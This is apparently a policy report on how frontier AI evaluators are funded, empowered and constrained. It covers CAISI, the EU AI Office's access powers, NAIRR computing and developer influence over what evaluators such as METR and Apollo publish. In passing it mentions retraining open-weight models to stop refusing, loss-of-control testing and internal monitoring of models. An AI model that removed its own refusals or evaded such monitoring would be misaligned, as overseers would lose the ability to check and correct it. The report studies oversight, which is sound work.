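The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors. The order covers only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's budget request also includes chemical and biological threats. CAISI therefore still has a broader remit than the new process, but far less money than the agencies running it.

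### Control from the White House

Within days of the order, Hsiao relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. By August, members of Congress were asking why publication had stopped, and in November the Associated Press stated as fact that CAISI no longer published its research.

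The White House was also taking closer control of CAISI's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage CAISI. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

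A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This is plausible, since the June order divides testing among several departments, but it doesn't explain why CAISI stopped publishing. When the Associated Press asked specific questions about CAISI, the White House didn't answer them and instead described Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report he had commissioned on AI risks.

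Supporters of the change think closer contact with the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. A warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. Critics worry that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. None of these accounts includes an example of the White House changing a finding, and the action against Anthropic shows that the administration doesn't always defer to developers. The end of publication is the more serious problem because outsiders can no longer check for such interference.

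National security can justify withholding the details of an attack or a dangerous chemical process, but it is a weaker reason for publishing nothing. AISI handles similarly sensitive information and still releases some results for individual models.

Like AISI, CAISI has no paying client to please. But the administration can replace its director, change whom its staff report to and stop it publishing, all without Congress changing its budget. Companies that want a more lenient evaluator can also lobby the administration rather than CAISI itself. Developers don't always lobby to weaken CAISI, though. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

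In its 2027 request, NIST told Congress that the extra money would let it publish eight frontier model reports in the first year instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029. Even if Congress approves the full $28 million, none of these reports will be published if the White House doesn't allow CAISI to publish.

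## The EU AI Office: contracts, legal powers and costs placed on developers

AISI and CAISI both need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission also buys some evaluation work from outside organisations and expects developers to pay much of the remaining cost.

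The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale damage, for example to public health or security.

### The €9 million tender

The Commission doesn't appear to publish how much the AI Office spends on testing models or how many staff do this work. The clearest guide to its spending is a tender for technical help with AI safety, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued at €9.08 million. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, provides the money, and bids were due by August 25, 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

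The Commission divided the work into six lots. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the value of four of them:

- €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- €2 million for cyberattacks
- €1.8 million for loss of control
- €1.2 million for harmful manipulation

That leaves about €2.3 million for the other two, one of which covers sociotechnical risks such as the erosion of democratic processes.

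Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and where to set thresholds for concern. They also build new tests, which the tender text in the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence act* describes as "private to the Commission". Outsiders won't be able to check these tests for mistakes, as is also the case with the NSA's classified tests.

FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the first lot. It has promised threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The other members include SaferAI, SecureBio and the research centre GovAI. SecureBio (2026) says it already had a similar contract with CAISI. METR's contract to advise the AI Office on loss of control probably belongs to the third lot, and FAR.AI's work on manipulation to the fourth.

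These sums are small. At $1.16 to the euro, the whole tender is worth about $10.5 million, roughly CAISI's annual budget. A €1.8 million lot would pay about seven specialists for one year at $300,000 each, with nothing left for computing. The $500,000 that Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI for its work on manipulation is more than a third of the value of the manipulation lot. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

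### When the Commission can test a model

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for testing a model. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has requested don't settle the question. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Before testing a model on either ground, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

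*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access that the European Commission can demand, which includes the model's source code, its trained parameters and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also set minimum connection speeds and make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. METR has to negotiate with developers for this kind of help.

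Deeper access matters because a model's answers don't reveal all of its dangers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find latent risks.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It normally has to choose them through an open call or from a list based on one, though it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources shared with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. If they did, most experienced evaluators would be excluded. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

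Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation specifies who pays. The experts act on the Commission's behalf, so the Commission will presumably pay them. The developer has to provide the access, so it will probably pay for the staff time, equipment and security involved. It is less clear who would pay for the tokens. A developer might ask the Commission for list price, but the regulation forbids technical "or other constraints" that materially impede an evaluation. A million-dollar bill could well be such a constraint for an office that put only €9 million into its main tender.

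Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, so refusing access just to save the cost of a test would make no financial sense.

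The Commission can also act before it opens a formal case. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, which the British government can't do.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Commission will probably run few tests itself. Most outside testing in response to the Act will probably result from the Code of Practice, which sets out one way for developers to comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that developers can show compliance by other means.

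The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to test a model themselves and, with two exceptions, to have independent outside evaluators test it too.

A developer can skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score at most slightly higher on relevant quick benchmarks and not create materially different dangers. A cheaper version of an existing flagship could often qualify, but a much more capable successor shouldn't. The earlier model must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared. This last requirement should make it harder to exempt a long series of small upgrades, although the developer makes the comparison itself.

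The other exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, it can proceed without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. An exception like this is probably necessary while so few organisations can do the work, but a developer could abuse it by offering unattractive terms and then reporting that it had found nobody.

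The developer chooses the evaluator, who must have relevant expertise and good information security, and be willing to protect commercial secrets. The evaluator must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The Code doesn't specify how much fee income would make an evaluator dependent. The evaluator Irregular, which has four frontier developers among its clients, would be a difficult case.

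The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The AI Office presented the plan to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and they suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The scores would apply to evaluators that developers engage, while experts appointed by the Commission have separate rules.

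Signatories must give evaluators enough time, information, computing power and engineering support. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, longer than the 48 to 72 hours in which Irregular typically delivers results. Where appropriate, evaluators should have access to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

These obligations are affordable for a large developer. Suppose it commissions a separate test for each of the four risks that the Code names (the same four covered by the tender's priced lots), with three people working on each for 20 days. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the labour would cost $288,000. Model use could add as much as $1 million per test at the high estimate, bringing the total to about $4.3 million. That is roughly a quarter of €15 million, the lower of the two limits on fines.

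The developer clearly has to pay for the computing. It is less clear who must pay the evaluator's staff, because the Code requires adequate staffing but lets the developer rely on the evaluator's word that it has enough people. METR could therefore test a model under the Code and pay its staff from donations, and its donors would then be subsidising the developer's legal compliance.

After a release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators and can't retaliate against those who follow basic rules on safety and disclosure. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. This limit is a big improvement on a contract that requires the developer's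 written approval, but it doesn't cover tests before release, where confidentiality agreements still apply.

| | Test by the Commission | Outside test before release, under the Code | Outside access after release, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The Commission | The developer | The developer, using published criteria |
| Who pays for model use | Not specified | The developer | The developer |
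| Who pays the evaluator's staff | Presumably the Commission | Not specified | Not specified |
| Limits on publication | Experts must protect confidential information | Confidentiality agreements apply | Normally a delay of at most 30 business days |

Before releasing a model, signatories of the Code must also send the AI Office a report describing the access and resources their outside evaluators received. The office can therefore find out whether an evaluator had four weeks or three days to test the model, even if the developer leaves this out of the public system card.

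### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In October, news emerged that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

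On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the Commission seems not to have used its power to test a model in either case.

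The main legal difficulty is the Act's exemption for research, because the incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If these lawyers are right, the AI Office will have little authority over a model while a company is still testing it, which is when outside scrutiny could most easily affect the decision to release it.

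A fine that held developers responsible for mistakes like Irregular's would probably also lead them to supervise outside evaluators more closely. That should make the tests safer, but it would give developers more control over evaluators who are supposed to be independent.

### What developers still control

The clearest advantage of a legal right is that a developer can't end the AI Office's access by declining to renew an agreement. Developers may also voluntarily offer better access to avoid a formal demand, much as companies often settle disputes to avoid going to court.

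But Article 92 doesn't require developers to submit every new model for testing, and the process can be slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the Commission was still assessing the company's replies in December. Developers may release several models in that time. AISI has no right of access, but it may well test more models before release than the AI Office does. I think the EU's power is more useful for when cooperation fails than as a replacement for voluntary testing.

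Developers also largely decide what counts as safe. Under the Code, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though they have to justify them to the AI Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone won't reveal the judgements behind a safety claim, such as when a developer decided it had tested enough. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

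Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, and the AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists suggested questions about how long evaluators should stay, what they should be able to see and when a developer could redact their findings. The list doesn't include who should pay the evaluators.

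## Public computing for academic evaluators

University groups also test frontier models, usually on much smaller budgets than METR or the government institutes. Several governments let researchers use public supercomputers free of charge, and the main American programme also passes on donations from technology companies. With enough processors, a university can run any open-weight model, but it can't run GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2 on public hardware because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights and sell only access. To test those models, someone has to pay the developer or persuade it to donate credits.

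### The National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a two-year pilot in January 2024. At the launch, 11 federal agencies and 25 outside partners contributed, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. NSF now counts 13 agencies besides itself and 28 outside partners.

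The agencies mostly provide supercomputers, data and advice. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported systems with NVIDIA's H100 or similar processors, about 1,360 chips in all. Running continuously, these chips would provide about 12 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). That would be enough for fewer than 240 projects of 50,000 GPU-hours each, and some NAIRR machines also serve other NSF programmes.

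Companies pledged computing, credits and staff time. The table shows the pledges that matter most to someone testing language models.

| Partner | Pledge to the pilot | Models an evaluator could test with it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | Downloadable models |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud | Downloadable models, and OpenAI models on Azure |
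| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts | OpenAI models |
| Anthropic | API access for 10 researchers on climate-related projects | Claude, but only for climate work |

OpenAI's $1 million is about 2% of what NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI together pledged. It would pay for 50 tests at $20,000 each, or for a single test of a thousand very long agent runs. Microsoft's credits could pay for more testing, since researchers can spend them on OpenAI's models as well as on processors. Anthropic may have relaxed its terms. By January 2026, NAIRR listed Anthropic as a model service alongside OpenAI, and UCR Research Computing's *KB008*, a guide for researchers at the University of California, Riverside, mentions API credits from both companies without any climate condition.

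This access to computing is not permanent. NAIRR slides from January 2026 list NVIDIA's cloud service, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause", without giving a reason. The companies may have used up what they pledged. Public machines also get retired. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, noted in 2024 that the pilot's largest computer, Summit, was due to retire that October.

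### Applying for an award

Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States. They can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time. Reviews run roughly monthly, and at least two reviewers assess each proposal. A committee then matches successful projects to particular machines or credits. Applicants hear within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

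Someone who applies on the day a model comes out could therefore wait almost four months to test it. Applicants for a start-up award get a decision in two weeks, but the award covers only one resource for up to three months. It suits a small benchmark, or a trial run to estimate how much computing the full study needs.

The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives two examples of excellent applications. One asks for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another kind of chip, to train models. The other asks for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens to run a public question-answering service for a year, though it miscalculates the monthly bill as $1,335 instead of $1,375. An evaluator who won $16,000 would have 16 times the usual grant from a developer's own researcher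 programme, but OpenAI's $1 million would cover only 62 awards of that size.

NVIDIA's awards are also substantial. The Taiwanese technology site TechNews, in *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026), reported that they provide at least four of the company's DGX machines for a month. At eight GPUs per machine, that is about 23,000 GPU-hours.

NAIRR gives no money for the research itself and expects applicants to have other funding. A group with no grant to pay a student or engineer can't do much with 50,000 GPU-hours.

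Researchers must also make their results openly available, and NAIRR publishes the title, abstract and leader of every project. These are reasonable conditions for public support, but they may deter people who test for dangerous capabilities and need to keep their questions private. A group might satisfy the rule on results by publishing only its scores and methods, but it would be wise to check first.

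The matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that provides resources. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. That protects a researcher who plans to study a downloadable model on a public supercomputer. A researcher who needs OpenAI's credits to look for faults in OpenAI's models can't use this option, so the company may learn about the project before it starts. This is still better than a developer's own programme, where the company makes the whole decision, because independent reviewers judge the proposal's merit.

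### How many projects test frontier models

NAIRR supported 35 projects in its first round. NSF's director said reviewers had approved 50 but there weren't enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. By September 2026, NSF put the total at over 800.

NSF doesn't appear to have published the share of NAIRR pilot projects that evaluate frontier models. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* mentions work on language model safety and security, but also on permafrost, agricultural pests and medical imaging. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, published after more than 150 awards, describes a similar spread, from AI innovation and cybersecurity to healthcare and wildfire detection.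 An outsider could count the evaluation projects from the award abstracts NAIRR publishes. The share is probably small, because the programme serves every field that uses AI and also supports classroom teaching.

At least one first-round award was for an evaluation, an empirical study of accuracy and robustness proposed by Vivek Srikumar, who teaches computing at the University of Utah.

NAIRR has become less explicit about safety. In May 2024, its priorities included research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", according to University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). The current list instead has "interpretability, security and trust", in an item that also covers AI for scientific discovery. Reviewers consider how well a proposal fits the list. Most evaluations could still qualify, and one of the programme's examples is benchmarking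 models "for capabilities, security, and trust". But an applicant might now do better to describe a safety test as a security test.

### Funding after the pilot

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). On September 1, NSF announced an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (2026). It pays for a portal, training, user support and coordination, while NAIRR will still depend on agencies and companies for the computing.

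NSF has also started a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The hubs may help universities that have few processors of their own.

NAIRR's legal basis and funding are less secure than the word "permanent" suggests. FedScoop reported that when NSF invited bids for the operations centre, Congress had not passed any of the bills that would write NAIRR into law. The President has asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from $8.75 billion in 2026 to $3.96 billion in 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the AI part of the request at $655.2 million, less than NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025, and gives no separate figure for NAIRR.

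The cuts to ordinary grants may be a bigger threat to academic evaluators. NSF estimates that under the President's request it would fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. Since NAIRR awards don't cover wages, a group could win free computing but be unable to pay anyone to use it. NSF can also end grants early. In 2025 it cancelled many that officials considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes.

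### What public processors can test

A downloaded model gives a researcher much of the access that OpenAI grants only to chosen assessors. The researcher can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, inspect its internals as it runs, and change parts of it to see what happens. The copy also stays the same, so another group can repeat the test years later. A developer can update or retire a closed model at any time, after which outsiders can no longer check old results.

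Public computing also makes long agent tests affordable. Suppose a large open-weight model runs on 16 GPUs and processes 5,000 tokens a second, input and output combined. An award of 50,000 GPU-hours would then cover about 56 billion tokens, enough for 560 runs of 100 million tokens each. At $10 per million tokens, the same number from a closed model would cost about $560,000. The speed is an assumption, and a poorly configured system could be much slower, but even at a tenth of that speed, evaluators would get 56 runs without paying for tokens.

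The results apply only to the model tested. If a retrained open-weight model gives good advice on making a toxin, that is a reason to worry about closed models of similar ability, but it doesn't show what they would do. Researchers also can't use public processors to test the filters and account monitoring around a developer's hosted model, or to get access to a closed model before its release.

*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) used publicly available models and ran all its language model benchmarks on the National Research Platform, an NSF-supported computing network. *ARA* (2026), by a European team, tests whether AI agents can assess the reproducibility of research. The University of Konstanz provided processors for the models the team ran itself, and a laboratory at ETH Zürich supplied credits for Google's Gemini. The team also had to find credits for OpenAI's models.

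*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a study of how to predict models' performance on new tasks, had support from the Spanish government, the EU's Horizon Europe programme, Microsoft and Open Philanthropy. The researchers still thanked OpenAI for research access to several closed models. Acknowledgements rarely give amounts, so it's hard to tell whether such groups could have managed without the donations.

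### Britain's twentyfold expansion

The UK AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In the 2025 Spending Review, the government promised to expand its capacity twentyfold. Civil Service World listed the expansion among the projects in the £2 billion AI Opportunities Action Plan, along with £240 million for AISI, up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies and £48 million for PhD students. If those last three all come out of the £2 billion, about £1.2 billion is left for the computers and the rest of the plan, so the computers could receive several times as much as AISI.

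The expansion could let a British university that studies open-weight models run larger models, repeat its tests more often and retrain models as well as prompt them. However, the government's stated purpose for the expansion is the discovery and advancement of AI technologies, so evaluators will have to compete for computing time with people who want to build models or use them in science.

Even twenty times as many processors won't cover the cost of querying closed models. NAIRR does offer limited credits from developers alongside public machines. A modest fund for API use, alongside the supercomputers, would fill this gap in Britain. For example, £1 million a year, less than 0.1% of that £1.2 billion, would pay for more than 60 tests at $20,000 each.

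### What €200 a month buys

The Lamarr Institute, a publicly funded German centre for AI research, gives each working group at the University of Bonn a default budget of €200 a month for OpenAI's models and €100 for models from the French developer Mistral. One person in each group manages the access keys and monitors the costs, and can't share the keys outside the project or the university. A group that needs a larger budget has to ask the institute.

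The table shows what €200 ($232 at $1.16 to the euro) buys on GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The assumptions are that each question uses 500 input and 1,500 output tokens, that 5% of tokens in the agent runs are output, and that the group gets no discount for cached text.

| Type of test | Tokens per run | Cost per run | Runs for €200 |
|---|---|---|---|
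| One question | 2,000 | $0.08 | 2,900 |
| Short agent task | 2 million | $24 | 9 |
| Long agent task | 100 million | $1,200 | Less than a fifth of one |

The budget is adequate for question sets. A group could run a 600-question test, the size of DualChem, on the model four times a month and have money left over. A thousand short agent runs, however, would cost $24,000, more than eight years of the group's OpenAI budget. Discounts for cached text might halve the cost, as they do on Fable 5.2, but the group would still need over four years to pay for the test, and OpenAI would have replaced the model long before then.

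Groups can request increases, so some presumably use much more than the default. But the default affects which projects people think of starting. A PhD student can try a new set of questions without asking anyone, but even a small agent test requires a request to the institute's managing director in Bonn.

The default also leaves out Anthropic and Google, so a group that wants to compare the leading models needs another source of access. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a university study of whether models can tell who wrote a text, relied on credits from Google's academic programme and from Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. An individual, Bin Hu, contributed the Anthropic credits. One of the researchers had a Canadian government grant, but according to the acknowledgements, the Google and Pangram awards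 "enabled this research".

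## How dependence on developers affects what evaluators report

A university group that relies on a developer's credits and a well-funded nonprofit that relies on its permission both depend on the company they are testing to let their next project go ahead. Developers can influence what such evaluators publish in several ways, few of which involve asking for a more favorable conclusion.

### Five routes of influence

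Developers' influence starts with the choice of evaluator. A developer can invite a group whose methods it likes and leave out one whose earlier findings embarrassed it, and readers rarely learn how it chose. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, giving up to two points for how fully a report explained each of various parts of its context. The selection and payment of evaluators got the lowest average score, 0.15. Seventeen of the reports, including all those by METR and AISI, gave no information about it. The scores measure only disclosure, so they aren't evidence of flaws in the tests.

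Developers also set the scope and timing of evaluations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Under OpenAI's latest agreement with METR, OpenAI chose the training run for METR to examine, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but METR sets its own priorities within that run.

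Many agreements let the developer check a report before publication, and some let it refuse permission.

A developer can withdraw an evaluator's access after the evaluator publishes. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that CAISI's testing agreements now also cover Google, Microsoft and xAI, but that they aren't contracts and companies can leave at any time. SE Gyges similarly complains that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Researchers without any agreement are more exposed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models risk legal threats as well as losing access. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, a legal protection like that offered to outside cybersecurity testers.

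Finally, evaluators can censor themselves. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. Staff may say that a company's safety policy lacks a particular component, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer is close to being able to do some task. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. These rules are reasonable, since even confirming that METR lacks access to a model can reveal something. But they also mean that an employee who learns something damaging in confidence can't hint at it in public.

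### The expected cost of a critical report

A simple illustrative model shows why evaluators might be cautious even if developers seldom retaliate. Suppose access to a developer's models is worth V to an evaluator each period, such as a year. If the evaluator publishes a critical report, it has a probability p of permanently losing that access, starting next period. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit next period.

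Losing access would cost dV next period, d²V in the period after that, and so on. The whole series adds up to dV/(1−d), so the expected loss is:

p·d·V/(1−d)

With V = 1, p = 0.2 and d = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8. To break even, the evaluator would need to gain at least 80% of the value of one period's access from publishing the criticism, even though it has only a one-in-five chance of losing anything.

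| Change to the example | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 |
| The chance of losing access falls to 0.1 | 0.40 |
| The developer guarantees access for the next three periods | 0.41 |
| The evaluator would lose access for only one period | 0.16 |
| The discount factor rises to 0.95 | 3.80 |

A legal right of access would lower p, and so would a developer's fear of bad press if it dropped a critic. V is lower for an evaluator that can do much of its work on open-weight models or has agreements with several developers. A lower d also reduces the loss, but that is little reassurance, because it means the evaluator doesn't expect to operate for long. The loss is greatest for groups with the most ambitious long-term plans.

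The model leaves out the risk that being too soft could lose an evaluator its readers and donors. It also treats a report as either critical or not, when an evaluator can usually choose milder wording. Changing a result would be dishonest and might ruin the evaluator if anyone found out. Dropping an unflattering sentence or accepting a redaction is much less risky, so if dependence affects reports, these small concessions should be more common than false results.

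### Publication clauses

Besides requiring written approval before publication, the contract extracts that OpenAI has released treat as confidential the outputs of "Non-Public Models" and anything the assessor discovers by using them. That term includes individual versions and snapshots that are still unreleased when the assessor wants to publish. If an assessor found a problem in an early checkpoint, or in a version without safeguards that OpenAI never intended to release, the finding would apparently remain confidential even after the finished model came out.

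OpenAI says publicly that it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but the extract doesn't limit its review to those grounds. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. The extracts are only illustrative, and some assessors may have negotiated better terms.

More recent agreements give evaluators more freedom. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed up Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded assessments. According to Apollo's account of its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

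The rule on interviews is stricter. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo confirmed it independently. If OpenAI refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal, which is useful because it makes refusing embarrassing for the developer.

Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

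On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

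| | Can the developer block the report? | What do readers learn about removed material? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published contract extracts | Yes, by withholding written approval | The extracts don't provide for any notice |
| METR's pilot with four developers, early 2026 | No, but a developer could withdraw itself and its evidence | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic, late 2026 | No | METR disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing |
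| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo says it will publish two reports | Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

These terms have improved considerably, but the changes mostly protect the evaluator's right to state a conclusion. Readers often still have to trust that conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep full editorial control, and warn that overly restrictive review procedures could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

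### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR gives the most detailed public account of these compromises in its own *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot in the table. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose, and METR used the approved information to write a public report on the industry. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

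Any company could also withdraw before approving the release of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. This probably made companies more willing to join an untested exercise. But a company with alarming evidence would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, and readers wouldn't have known that a company had left.

Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. A statement at the top of the report says that, apart from the redactions it notes, no company removed anything important to the conclusions, but METR says the companies did remove several interesting details that supported its main claims. Readers can't tell how much supporting evidence was removed or by which companies.

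METR also made concessions that no contract required. Its need for good relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Cutting weak, marginal claims is normally good editing, but it biases a report if flattering claims are held to a lower standard. METR doesn't say whether they were.

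METR stands by its conclusions, and few organisations describe their compromises this frankly. Its account is good evidence that dependence on developers affected how it presented those conclusions, but it can't show whether METR would have judged the risk differently if the companies had been obliged to cooperate.

### FrontierMath

The developer's influence on FrontierMath came from funding. Epoch AI announced this benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. At the time, the leading models scored below 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper.

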